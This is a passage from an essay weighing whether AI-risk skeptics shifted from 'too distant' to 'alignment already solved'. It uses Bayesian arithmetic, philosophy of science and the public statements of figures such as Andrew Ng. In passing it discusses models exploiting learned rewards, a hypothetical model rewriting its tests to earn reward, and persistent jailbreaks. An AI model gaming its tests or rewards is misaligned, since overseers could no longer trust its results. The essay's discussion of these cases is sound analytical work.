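People also disagree about how much RLHF contributed to today's well-behaved chatbots. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces the method from the 2017 experiments through InstructGPT to ChatGPT. The researcher quotes Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, but finds this hard to believe. In comparisons, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an imitation-trained GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. If Christiano is right, the skeptics' case depends less on RLHF than the rejoinder assumes.

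The same researcher thinks this work differed very little from what someone trying to make AI more capable would have done. If so, companies would probably have developed RLHF anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask. That is roughly what skeptics who trust ordinary engineering predicted. The history of RLHF therefore shows that the early work was productive, but not that it was necessary.

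A skeptic who credits other people's work also has to explain why that work can now stop. Developers could never apply RLHF once and leave it alone. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting new feedback during training to prevent the system from exploiting mistakes in its learned scores.

### Bregman's charge of goalpost moving

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the historian Rutger Bregman accuses AI skeptics of moving the goalposts since 2021. First, he writes, they called language models "stochastic parrots" that only imitate human text. Then they said the models could mimic people but would never reason, then that no serious business was using them, and then that the industry was a financial bubble. He compares the skeptics to climate deniers, who gave up one claim after another while carbon dioxide kept rising.

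These claims are all about what AI can do or how much money it can make, not whether AI systems do what their developers intend. Anyone who thinks alignment is solved should agree with much of what Bregman says, because an AI that only parrots text can hardly know what people want. His evidence includes a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the growth of Anthropic's annualized revenue from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. This is a good answer to people who called AI useless, but it has no bearing on whether AI is aligned.

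The people Bregman criticizes also do not clearly share the conclusion that AI needs no special precautions. He names the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who came up with the parrot comparison, and agrees that critics like them were right to warn about biased training data and heavy energy use. Their concerns were mostly about different harms.

He also doesn't follow any one person through the whole sequence. He cites Bender and Gebru's parrot comparison from 2021 and a similar claim by Noam Chomsky from 2023, but he names nobody who gave up the earlier objections and then called AI a bubble. Writing that "they" said one thing and then another makes a changing group of people sound like one stubborn person.

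Bregman's history helps explain why skeptics would have needed a new argument. Doubts about AI's abilities support the argument that AI risk is too distant, and those doubts became harder to defend each year. But an honest skeptic would also have noticed this, so we can't use this history to identify which skeptics were honest.

### Baum's distinction between two kinds of skepticism

If some skeptics started from the conclusion, they presumably had a reason to want it. In 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguished intellectual from politicized skepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). Intellectual skeptics want to understand the subject better, while politicized skeptics express doubt publicly to achieve something else, as tobacco companies did when they questioned the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. A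 statement can serve both purposes, and politicized skepticism can still be correct.

One of the three motives Baum described was to protect the reputation and funding of AI research. Early researchers had made grand predictions that failed, and after a critical report in 1973 the British Science Research Council slashed its support for the field. Researchers who feared another collapse had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence.

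Another possible motive was to defend a worldview. Baum suggested that the psychologist Steven Pinker might have dismissed the danger because it did not fit his account of human progress, though Baum knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives. The last possible motive was to avoid regulation. Baum noted that Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had both expressed skepticism, and that regulation could cost their companies money. He presented this connection only as a possibility because he had no evidence of what they were thinking.

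These motives favor different arguments. Baum expected academics to focus on whether superintelligence was possible, because exaggerated predictions could embarrass their field. He expected companies to focus on whether it was dangerous, and perhaps to advertise the safety of their own designs. If he was right, the skeptics' usual argument could have changed from "too distant" to "already solved" because companies came to play a larger part in the debate, even if no individual skeptic changed arguments.

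Baum found little politicized skepticism in 2018. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack their opponents. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had quoted someone who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but apologized. Of 45 projects trying to build AI with general intelligence, only two dismissed its risks. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum wrote that there were "only hints" of AI companies spreading misinformation about their own technology, with the potential for much more. He thought companies would be more likely to do this if regulation threatened large profits.

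### Political money since 2025

By 2025 there were large profits and serious attempts at regulation. That August, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wanted light regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. About $8 million of that went toward defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was running for Congress.

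The donors also gave to other political causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the whole election cycle at $116 million, most of it to help Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements about political issues without naming its donors.

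Attacks on people who worry about AI have become more prominent too. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires. In 2018, Baum had seen the rarity of such attacks as a sign that the debate was still mostly honest.

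The evidence only partly fits Baum's forecast. He worried that companies would spread doubt about the dangers of superintelligence, but these political groups are mostly fighting over who should write the rules. A key dispute is whether a single federal system should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A person could think superintelligence extremely dangerous and still prefer one national law to fifty state laws. The spending shows that people with money in AI are willing to pay a lot to limit regulation, but it doesn't show that they paid anyone to argue that alignment is solved, or that Ng and LeCun hold their views for money.

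The other side also spent more. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, a group that supports stricter AI rules, put more than $63 million into the midterms, including $15 million to support Bores. Scripps News found that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised. Baum had considered that AI companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, but Anthropic was paying to elect candidates who wanted more regulation.

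Industry money did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million in Florida on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

### Incentives on the worried side

Skeptics can reply that worried people also have something to gain. Ng told the Senate that large companies can use fear of AI to get licensing rules that "pull up the ladder" on smaller rivals, especially those that release their software for anyone to use. He said non-profits can raise money to fight dangers they have exaggerated, and individuals can gain attention and speaking fees. He acknowledged that some people who promote these fears are sincere.

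His first point could explain Anthropic's political spending, but so could a sincere belief that AI is dangerous. The details of the rules a company supports are better evidence of its motive than the fact that it supports rules. A company that wants to shut out small competitors should favor requirements that are expensive for everyone, whereas rules that apply only to the largest developers would do little to help it. Ng told the Senate he would accept rules of the second kind, with stricter requirements for products that reach more people.

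Concern about AI does attract money. Roytburg reports an estimate by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that a small circle of donors has spent more than $1 billion to study or reduce extreme risks from AI. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, responded that AI has enormous potential benefits as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum recognize those risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right, and wealthy people's belief that the risk is small isn't an argument against that view either.

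Ng left out the people who gain when the public is not afraid of AI, such as companies that sell it and their investors. Anthropic belongs both in this group and among those who gain from fear, because it sells AI and also warns about it.

The most detailed criticism of the worried side's motives comes from someone on that side. *What just happened?* accuses alignment researchers at AI companies of "extremely motivated reasoning" about whether their work makes the world safer. One common argument was that faster progress now would leave less room for a sudden and dangerous jump later. For example, if companies use up the easy software improvements today, nobody can make them all at once when computers are much more powerful. *What just happened?* says people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, each time assuming that something else would hold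 AI back.

The conclusion that the work was helpful stayed the same, while the supposed limit on AI progress kept changing. Critics say something very similar about the skeptics. The researcher also says that the alignment community was long unwilling to criticize AI companies, and admits to once downvoting an online post on that subject, probably out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI.

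The skipped-stage argument can also be made against people who worry about AI risk. According to the same essay, Dario Amodei justified building GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI largely by saying that alignment researchers needed more capable models to study. That reasoning implies that at some point the models will be capable enough, and researchers should study them before anyone builds stronger ones. A researcher who has used this justification for years without saying that models are now capable enough is in much the same position as a skeptic who went from "too early" to "unnecessary".

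## When a belief may rationally outlive its first reason

A person can lose a reason for a belief and still be right to keep it. Someone who thinks a shop is shut because it is Sunday may learn that it is Monday, then walk past and see the shutters down. A skeptic who first dismissed AI risk as too distant and later as already solved may have been just as sensible. That depends on how much of her confidence came from thinking the risk was distant, and on how much she later learned about alignment.

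### The arithmetic of losing a reason

Suppose a skeptic in 2015 gives a 70 percent chance that powerful AI is distant and a 30 percent chance that alignment is easy. Assume for now that the two questions are independent, so learning the answer to one wouldn't change her estimate for the other, and that either fact would make special precautions unnecessary. The second assumption is generous to her, because a distant danger can still justify early work.

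She can be right in two ways. AI may be distant, which has a 70 percent chance. Otherwise AI is near, and she needs alignment to be easy. Her confidence that precautions are unnecessary is therefore

0.70 + (0.30 × 0.30) = 0.79, or 79 percent.

Then she learns that AI is near. The 70 percent disappears, and she is now right only if alignment is easy, which she never thought likely. So her confidence falls to 30 percent, even though she has heard nothing bad about alignment.

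Bayes's rule gives the amount of good news she needs to recover. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Her new odds equal her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds are 30/70 after the news and were 79/21 before it, so the likelihood ratio she needs is

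(79/21) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 8.8.

Well-behaved chatbots would provide that much evidence if, for example, they had an 88 percent chance of appearing in a world where alignment is easy and only a 10 percent chance in a world where it is hard. Many people who worry about AI would say the 10 percent is too low, because they expect weak systems to behave well even if alignment is hard.

Now take a second skeptic, who also gives a 70 percent chance that AI is distant but thinks alignment is 70 percent likely to be easy. He starts at 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.91, or 91 percent, and falls to 70 percent when he learns that AI is near. To get back to 91 percent he needs a likelihood ratio of

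(91/9) ÷ (70/30) ≈ 4.3.

On the day he gets the news, he can still say that precautions are probably unnecessary. The first skeptic can't, because at 30 percent she should think they are probably needed.

In general, if *d* is the chance that AI is distant and *e* is the chance that alignment is easy, the likelihood ratio needed for a full recovery is

1 + *d* / ((1 − *d*) × *e*).

Someone who was 90 percent sure that dangerous AI was distant, and 30 percent sure that alignment would be easy, would fall from 93 percent confidence that the risk was low to 30 percent after giving up the first belief. Returning to 93 percent would take evidence about alignment with a likelihood ratio of 31. The people who relied most on distance therefore need the most evidence about alignment before they can sound as confident as they used to.

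A skeptic may not need to regain all his confidence. The second skeptic could stay at 70 percent and publish the same opinion as before without readers noticing that he had become less sure. But 70 percent confidence that precautions are unnecessary leaves a 30 percent chance that they are needed, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks of fire. Whether he can still reject precautions depends on how burdensome they are, how bad the failure would be, and whether he thinks he is probably right.

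### When the same news bears on both questions

The independence assumption is doubtful. People learned largely from the success of language models that powerful AI might be near, and those models also gave some people their main reason to think alignment was easier than it had looked. If so, the evidence against the first skeptic's timeline also gave some reason to worry less about alignment.

Suppose that, with AI near, language models were twice as likely to succeed if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Their success then doubles her odds that alignment is easy from 3/7 to 6/7, and her confidence falls from 79 percent to 46 percent instead of 30. If they were 8.8 times as likely to succeed, her confidence doesn't fall at all. Their success could also have been evidence that alignment is hard. Someone who thinks it was half as likely if alignment is easy, perhaps because developers now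 rely on rewards that models learn to exploit, should have lowered her confidence to about 18 percent.

The news also arrived over several years. The table shows a skeptic gradually becoming less confident that advanced AI is far off and more confident in alignment. The figures are invented, but each row uses the same arithmetic as before.

| Stage | AI is distant | Alignment is easy, if AI is near | Precautions are unnecessary |
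|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 79% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | 10% | 70% | 73% |
| 5 | 0% | 79% | 79% |

Her confidence never falls below 72 percent, and an observer who read one article from each stage would think she had hardly reconsidered. She may still have been rational, but changing her mind gradually doesn't reduce the total evidence she needs. To go from 30 percent to 79 percent on alignment, she must have seen evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 8.8, and a critic can reasonably ask her what it was.

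### Why the evidence cannot all point one way

A rational person cannot expect every possible outcome to make her more confident. Dorling (1982) remarks in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that one can hardly design an experiment that will confirm one's own theory whatever its result.

To see why, suppose the first skeptic has learned that AI is near, gives alignment a 30 percent chance of being easy, and is waiting for the results of a safety test on a capable model. She thinks the model has an 80 percent chance of passing if alignment is easy and a 40 percent chance if it is hard. She therefore expects a pass with probability (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52. A pass would raise her confidence that alignment is easy to 0.24/0.52, or about 46 percent. A failure would lower it to 0.06/0.48, or 12.5 percent. The average of these two figures, weighted by the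 probability of each result, is her original 30 percent.

A rational person can't expect to be more confident tomorrow, on average, than she is today, because that expectation would already give her grounds to be more confident now. The possible changes can differ in size, though. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a model will pass a test should adjust her belief only a little if it passes, and nineteen times as far in the other direction if it fails.

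A skeptic might say that slow progress shows AI is distant, that fast progress with well-behaved models shows alignment is easy, and that fast progress with badly behaved models shows only that engineers have more bugs to fix. Slow progress and good behavior can both legitimately raise her confidence that the risk is low. Bad behavior must then lower it, because if some of the possible outcomes would raise her confidence, at least one other must lower it.

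People who worry about AI risk face the same constraint. A researcher who treats a model's cheating as evidence of danger must treat honest behavior as some evidence of safety, even if he suspects the model of hiding its aims. He can treat cheating as strong evidence and honest behavior as very weak evidence only if he was already nearly certain that the model would behave honestly.

### Which belief takes the blame

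When a prediction fails, scientists have to decide which belief to give up. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and assumptions about which other bodies are pulling on it. If the planet turns up somewhere else, the astronomer can conclude only that at least one of those laws or assumptions is wrong. The philosopher of science Worrall notes that Pierre Duhem explained this problem in 1906, some thirty years before Karl Popper's work on falsifiability. W. V. Quine later argued that hypotheses are tested against the evidence "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman, 2019). Philosophers call the supporting assumptions auxiliary hypotheses, and they call the difficulty of deciding which belief to blame the Duhem–Quine problem.

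Blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary hypothesis can look like an excuse and still be correct. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that there was no further planet. Astronomers then found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein showed that Newton's theory was at fault.

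Dorling used probability to work out when it is rational to blame an auxiliary assumption rather than the main theory. In his example, the Moon seemed to be very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace thought he had explained this with Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams later found an error in his calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers mostly kept the theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, which makes the Moon appear to speed up.

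Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer had been 90 percent confident in Newton's theory and 60 percent confident in the assumption about friction. Almost every serious rival to Newton's theory also failed to explain the Moon, so he gave only a fiftieth of the rivals' total probability to theories that would have predicted the result without friction. His formula is

new odds on the theory = old odds ÷ (1 + *r* × odds on the auxiliary),

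where *r* is that fraction. The old odds on the theory were 9 and the odds on the auxiliary were 1.5, so the new odds are 9 ÷ 1.03. The astronomer's confidence in Newton's theory falls from 90 percent to 89.7, while his confidence in the auxiliary falls from 60 percent to about 0.3.

An auxiliary can lose far more probability than the theory even if it started out more probable. When Dorling starts the theory at 60 percent and the auxiliary at 90, the theory falls only to 56 percent, while the auxiliary falls to about 7. The theory is protected because its rivals did no better. Karl Marx's theory lacked this protection when his prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism failed. His followers could blame an auxiliary, such as a mistaken assumption about how little power workers had, but nearly all the rival theories predicted that living standards would rise,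 so Dorling thinks the failure severely damaged Marx's theory.

Michael Strevens proposed a different model in 2001. It counts only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from learning that the theory and the auxiliary cannot both be true, and it divides the blame according to how probable each was beforehand. With Dorling's starting figures for the Moon, the theory and the auxiliary had a 54 percent chance of both being true. Ruling that out leaves 46 percent, including 36 percent for the case where Newton's theory is true and the auxiliary is false. The probability of Newton's theory therefore falls to 36/46, or 78 percent. Dorling's figure is much higher because he also counts the rivals' failure to explain the Moon. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two models and favors Dorling's.

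Dorling's formula assumes that the theory and the auxiliary are independent. Astronomers' belief in Newton's theory did not depend on thinking that tidal friction was small. But the first skeptic got 70 of her 79 percentage points of confidence in "no special precautions" from her assumption that AI is distant. The formula therefore doesn't show that she could drop that assumption and keep her conclusion almost untouched.

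The formula is more useful for a skeptic who already relies on alignment being easy. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that it is, and 60 percent confident that the developers of a leading model trained it competently. The model then rewrites its tests to earn a reward, and she blames a careless training run. If the model was certain to cheat if alignment is hard or its training was careless, but not otherwise, her confidence that alignment is easy falls to 78 percent and her confidence in the developers' competence falls to 13 percent.

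So she can blame the training run once and lose fairly little confidence. If a model from another developer also cheats, and she blames careless training again, her confidence should fall to 59 percent. A third case should lower it to 37 percent. Each excuse is reasonable by itself, but she can't keep making them and stay as confident as she was. The example is harsh because it treats cheating as certain if alignment is hard and leaves out every model that behaved well, but a skeptic who wants to include those models must also include the ones that misbehaved.

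Critics think calculations like Dorling's are too easy to adjust. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that these calculations, which she nicknamed "Dorling's Homework Problem" (mentioned in Hartmann 2024), fail to settle which hypothesis is to blame. A person who knows which belief she wants to save can look for starting probabilities that save it. To guard against this, Dorling insisted on choosing historically plausible figures without first deciding what they should show, and on checking that other reasonable figures gave much the same result.

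The skeptics' arithmetic can be abused in the same way. Whether they need a ratio of 8.8 or 4.3 depends on a single number, how likely alignment was to be easy, and few people wrote that number down in 2015. A skeptic who tries to recall it now has a motive to remember a high one. Mayo's remedy is to test the auxiliary hypothesis separately. Engineers could train the model again with more care and see whether it still cheats, instead of arguing about how likely a careless training run was.

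### Lakatos: judging a series of changes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought critics should judge a series of changes instead of a single one. In his account, a research program has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust when predictions fail. The program is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate facts that were already known.

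In Lakatos's terms, "no special precautions" is the skeptics' hard core, and in the protective belt they replaced the argument that the risk is distant with the argument that alignment is easy. Someone who began to say in 2023 that alignment was easy, because chatbots were already polite, was only explaining what people had already seen. Rohin Shah did better in 2019, when he predicted that AI would increasingly use concepts people can understand. Adrià Garriga-Alonso also risked being wrong when he expected jailbreaks to fade as models improved, although tests at FAR.AI did not support this. A skeptic who wanted to make her program progressive today could predict how often the next generation of models will cheat, and publish the figure before anyone tests them.

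Lakatos's standard is hard on the skeptics in one respect. Newton's laws yield many predictions once an astronomer adds a few assumptions, and the laws supply much of the content of those predictions. A recommendation against precautions predicts nothing, so all the skeptics' predictions have to come from the protective belt. If a skeptic replaces the whole belt, she keeps the recommendation but loses all the theory that once supported it.

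His standard also gives slow and uncertain verdicts. *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996) describes Lakatos as conceding that people can defend any hard core "progressively" in this way. He set no deadline for a verdict, and a program that looks degenerate can recover. When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, nobody could have known that it would fail where Neptune had succeeded.

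In the abstract of his 1979 paper on PhilArchive, Dorling presents his figures as support for Lakatos's view that a refutation may have "astonishingly little effect" on confidence in a hard core. Hartmann doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed. Dorling would have a skeptic adjust her confidence as soon as her prediction fails, using what she believed at the time, while Lakatos would wait to see whether her new argument predicts anything.

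### AGM: which beliefs a person holds most firmly

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief revision, now known by their initials as AGM, that does not use probabilities. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, including everything that follows from them. When she accepts a sentence that contradicts the set, she should remove only as much as she must to avoid the contradiction, then add the new sentence.

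There is usually more than one way to do this, so Gärdenfors added an ordering called epistemic entrenchment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that one belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. A person who has to choose between two beliefs gives up the less entrenched one. For example, she should generally give up a single factual claim rather than a law of nature, which explains a lot.

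Suppose a skeptic believes that powerful AI is distant (*d*) and that no special precautions are needed (*n*), then learns that *d* is false. Under Gärdenfors's definition, she keeps *n* only if "*d* or *n*" was more entrenched than *d*. Since "*d* or *n*" is logically equivalent to "if powerful AI is not distant, no special precautions are needed", she keeps her conclusion only if she was already more committed to that conditional than to *d*. She can't meet that condition by finding a new argument afterward.

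The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a related point with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to.

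Two skeptics could have agreed in 2015 that precautions against AI risk were unnecessary. One thought so partly because alignment seemed easy to him, so he still has a reason for his view after learning that AI is near. The other thought so only because AI was distant. She should now at least suspend judgment, and if she also believed that nearby AI would require precautions, she should support them. Their articles from 2015 might not reveal their different reasons, especially if both wrote only about distance.

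The theory is weaker at judging whether a person should have held a belief so firmly in the first place. On Gärdenfors's rationale, "no special precautions" should be fairly easy to give up, because it explains very little. But the formal rules allow someone to entrench it deeply. Makinson later described a version in which some core beliefs are immune to revision and a person rejects any new information that conflicts with them. A skeptic with "no special precautions" in her core could accept that AI is near, since that doesn't contradict her core belief, and reject any combination of evidence that does. Her beliefs would be consistent, but she would still be moving the goalposts.

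### Harman: forgetting why one believed something

Gilbert Harman took a more permissive view in his 1986 book *Change in View*. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, explains that Harman contrasted two theories. On the foundations theory, people must keep track of their reasons for each belief and drop any belief that no longer has an adequate one. Harman objected that people forget most of their reasons and would only clutter their minds by trying to remember them, so under this theory they would have to abandon most of their beliefs. On the coherence theory, which he preferred, people should abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

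Harman's rule allows a skeptic who dismissed AI risk years ago and has forgotten why to keep her view until she finds something wrong with it. But a skeptic who remembers dismissing the risk because she thought AI was far off, and who now accepts that it is near, believes that her reason was no good. The rule doesn't allow her to keep her view unless she has another reason for it.

Even Harman's opponents, the foundations theorists, allow a person to keep a belief after one justification fails, as long as an independent justification remains (Doyle 1992, *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*). Doyle argues that their approach differs less from Harman's than people suppose, since both try to avoid unnecessary changes. The two sides disagree mainly about the person who cannot say what her reason is. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the intuitive view that it is irrational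 to keep believing something after its original evidence has been undermined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes an opposing view, on which merely believing a claim gives a person some justification for it. If that view is right, a skeptic has slight justification for her long-standing conclusion simply because she already believes it.

Feldman takes a middle position. He no longer knows how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are generally right, and this justifies the belief now. He thinks a belief that next Sunday will be sunny would be unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor any general reason to trust himself about the weather. A half-remembered view about the future of AI is much more like the belief about Sunday, because few people have a record of being right about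 such things.

Harman and the Bayesians disagree most sharply about whether a skeptic should become less confident for a while after losing her first reason. Harman thought belief was mostly all or nothing, partly because nobody could store all the probabilities that Bayesian updating requires. He also proposed a Get Back Principle, under which people should not give up a belief they can immediately and rationally reinstate. A skeptic who already has a good argument that alignment is easy would therefore never need to stop believing that precautions are unnecessary. On the Bayesian view, she usually should become less confident, because she used to have two ways of being right and now has one.

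The word "immediately" limits how far the Get Back Principle can excuse a change of argument. The principle covers a skeptic who already had the second reason when the first one failed, but not one who lost her only reason in 2020 and went on rejecting precautions until she found another in 2023.

### Four tests for a change of argument

Although these theories disagree, they suggest four questions that an observer can put to anyone who has kept a conclusion and changed the reason, including people who worry about AI:

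1. Did the person hold or predict the second reason before the first one failed?
2. Did the person admit that the first reason had failed?
3. Did the person become less confident, at least for a while?
4. Has the person said what evidence would reverse the conclusion?

An early record of the second reason matters because it fixes the number people are most tempted to invent later. With it, we can tell a skeptic who needs a likelihood ratio of 8.8 from one who needs 4.3. It is also the best available evidence that someone could have held the same conclusion without believing AI was distant. The record should be specific, since a determined reader can find a hint of almost any argument in an old interview. Even a specific record shows only that the person didn't invent the reason afterward. Someone who has called alignment easy since 2014 may have had poor grounds for it all along.

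Admitting that a forecast failed shows that the person saw the evidence and recognized that it counted against their view. The admission is most convincing if it comes before a replacement argument is available. Silence is weaker evidence of goalpost moving than it seems, because people rarely publish about their own failed forecasts, and someone who still thinks AI is distant has nothing to admit. Suppose that six in ten honest updaters would admit the failure, compared with two in ten goalpost movers. An admission would then triple the odds that the person updated honestly, and silence would halve them.

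How large a drop in confidence an observer should expect depends on the skeptic's starting point. A skeptic who relied almost entirely on distance should have dropped sharply, unless strong evidence about alignment arrived at the same time. One who always thought alignment was easy might have dropped only from 91 percent to 70, and the gradual updater in the table never lost more than seven points. Since few skeptics publish probabilities, observers may have to look for indirect signs, such as a call for more testing or support for a temporary precaution. A lack of such signs counts most against skeptics who had treated distance as decisive.

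The question about reversing the conclusion follows from the rule that the evidence cannot all point one way. If good behavior by AI systems makes a skeptic more confident, she should be able to describe behavior that would make her less so. Her answer has to be something people could observe in time to act on, which rules out "I'll worry when an AI takes over a country." A better answer would specify a kind of misbehavior, how often it must occur, and how much effort developers must first have put into preventing it. If that result arrives and she then changes the conditions, she has visibly moved the goalposts. This is the only one of the four tests that a skeptic can still choose to pass, because the others depend on what she has already said and done.

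## What individual skeptics said from 2015 to 2026

Andrew Ng seems to come closest to moving from "too distant" to "already solved", though he never gave up the first argument and was still saying in 2026 that human-level AI was decades away. Other prominent skeptics fit the pattern less well. Yann LeCun has combined both arguments since 2016, and David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg have mostly argued about other things. The skeptics' dated statements are weaker evidence of goalpost moving than a pair of famous quotations. But Ng, at least, has shortened a forecast and changed his emphasis without saying he had been wrong.

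### Andrew Ng added an argument

In 2015 Ng told Splinter why he thought human-level AI was far off. He said translation software had been trained on more paired English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn very differently from machines. That inference was reasonable at the time and still partly holds, because language models now translate well but still need far more text than any person does. When the interviewer asked whether AI might be sentient in 40 years, Ng didn't give a direct answer.

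He was also addressing a different fear from the one he took up later. In 2015 he talked about software that might "turn evil" and about whether computers were on a path to consciousness. In March 2017, Stanford GSB (2017) reported that he saw no clear path to sentient AI and that he repeated his comparison with overpopulation on Mars. But people who worry about misalignment think an AI can be dangerous without being sentient or evil, like the steelworks AI that drains a river.

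By late 2023 Ng was discussing misalignment directly. In an October letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), he wrote that he had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen. Some worried that a criminal might use AI to make a bioweapon, and others that an AI might wipe people out unknowingly, as people have done to other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague". Still, asking them suggests that he wanted to understand the subject and was not only protecting a conclusion.

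In December Ng described an experiment of his in a letter, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could call functions, or pieces of software, that a user supplied. Ng gave it a pretend function for starting a global nuclear war, then asked it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and told it that humans were the biggest cause. He tried many prompts, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead suggested options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

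The experiment answers one old worry, that a machine would take an instruction literally because it lacked knowledge of what else people cared about. GPT-4 treated nuclear war as an unacceptable climate policy. But people who worry about AI would have expected that result too. They are concerned about more capable systems, and about failures less obvious than a button marked "nuclear war". If a skeptic gave this result a 99 percent chance and a worried researcher gave it 95 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.04, far below the 4.3 or 8.8 that a skeptic might need to recover lost confidence.

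The number of attempts also matters. When a failure never occurs in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb is that its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Fifty attempts without a failure would therefore rule out a rate above about 6 percent. Ng would have needed about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, the figure he gave the Senate for an AI going rogue. Even then, he would have measured only how often GPT-4 fails in this scenario, while his Senate figure covers every leading system for a century.

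Ng's letter contains better evidence that he had learned something. He wrote that a year earlier, toxic answers or dangerous instructions might have surprised an innocent user, but that this had become much less likely. He said developers had tuned these models with RLHF and related methods. So he named a technical change and explained what it had improved, as the charitable reading requires. The closest he came to saying that alignment was already solved was calling the models "quite safe", though not perfect. Thubron reports in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* that Ng also wrote on X that the technology would become safer still "as AI safety research progresses". In 2015 he had thought it unproductive to work on preventing AI from turning evil. He may have regarded RLHF as a different kind of work, but by 2023 he was counting on safety research to continue.

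Ng still maintained that powerful AI was distant. *L'AGI n'arrivera pas avant plusieurs décennies, voire plus* reports that in September 2024 he said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "many decades away, maybe even longer", and that companies promising it within a year or two had lowered the bar by redefining it. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* quotes him as saying that "we are closer than before" but still many decades from an AI that matches human intelligence. In January 2026, he proposed a new version of the Turing test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) to help people tell whether AGI had arrived. That March, QOSHE carried the headline *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026).

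His forecast did become much shorter. In 2015 he spoke of dangerous AI arriving in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and by 2024 he expected human-level AI in many decades. An AI could match people without endangering them, so the two forecasts are not quite about the same event, but the change still undermines his comparison with Mars. If "many decades" means fifty years, children alive today will probably see human-level AI, and few people would call it unproductive to plan for something that close.

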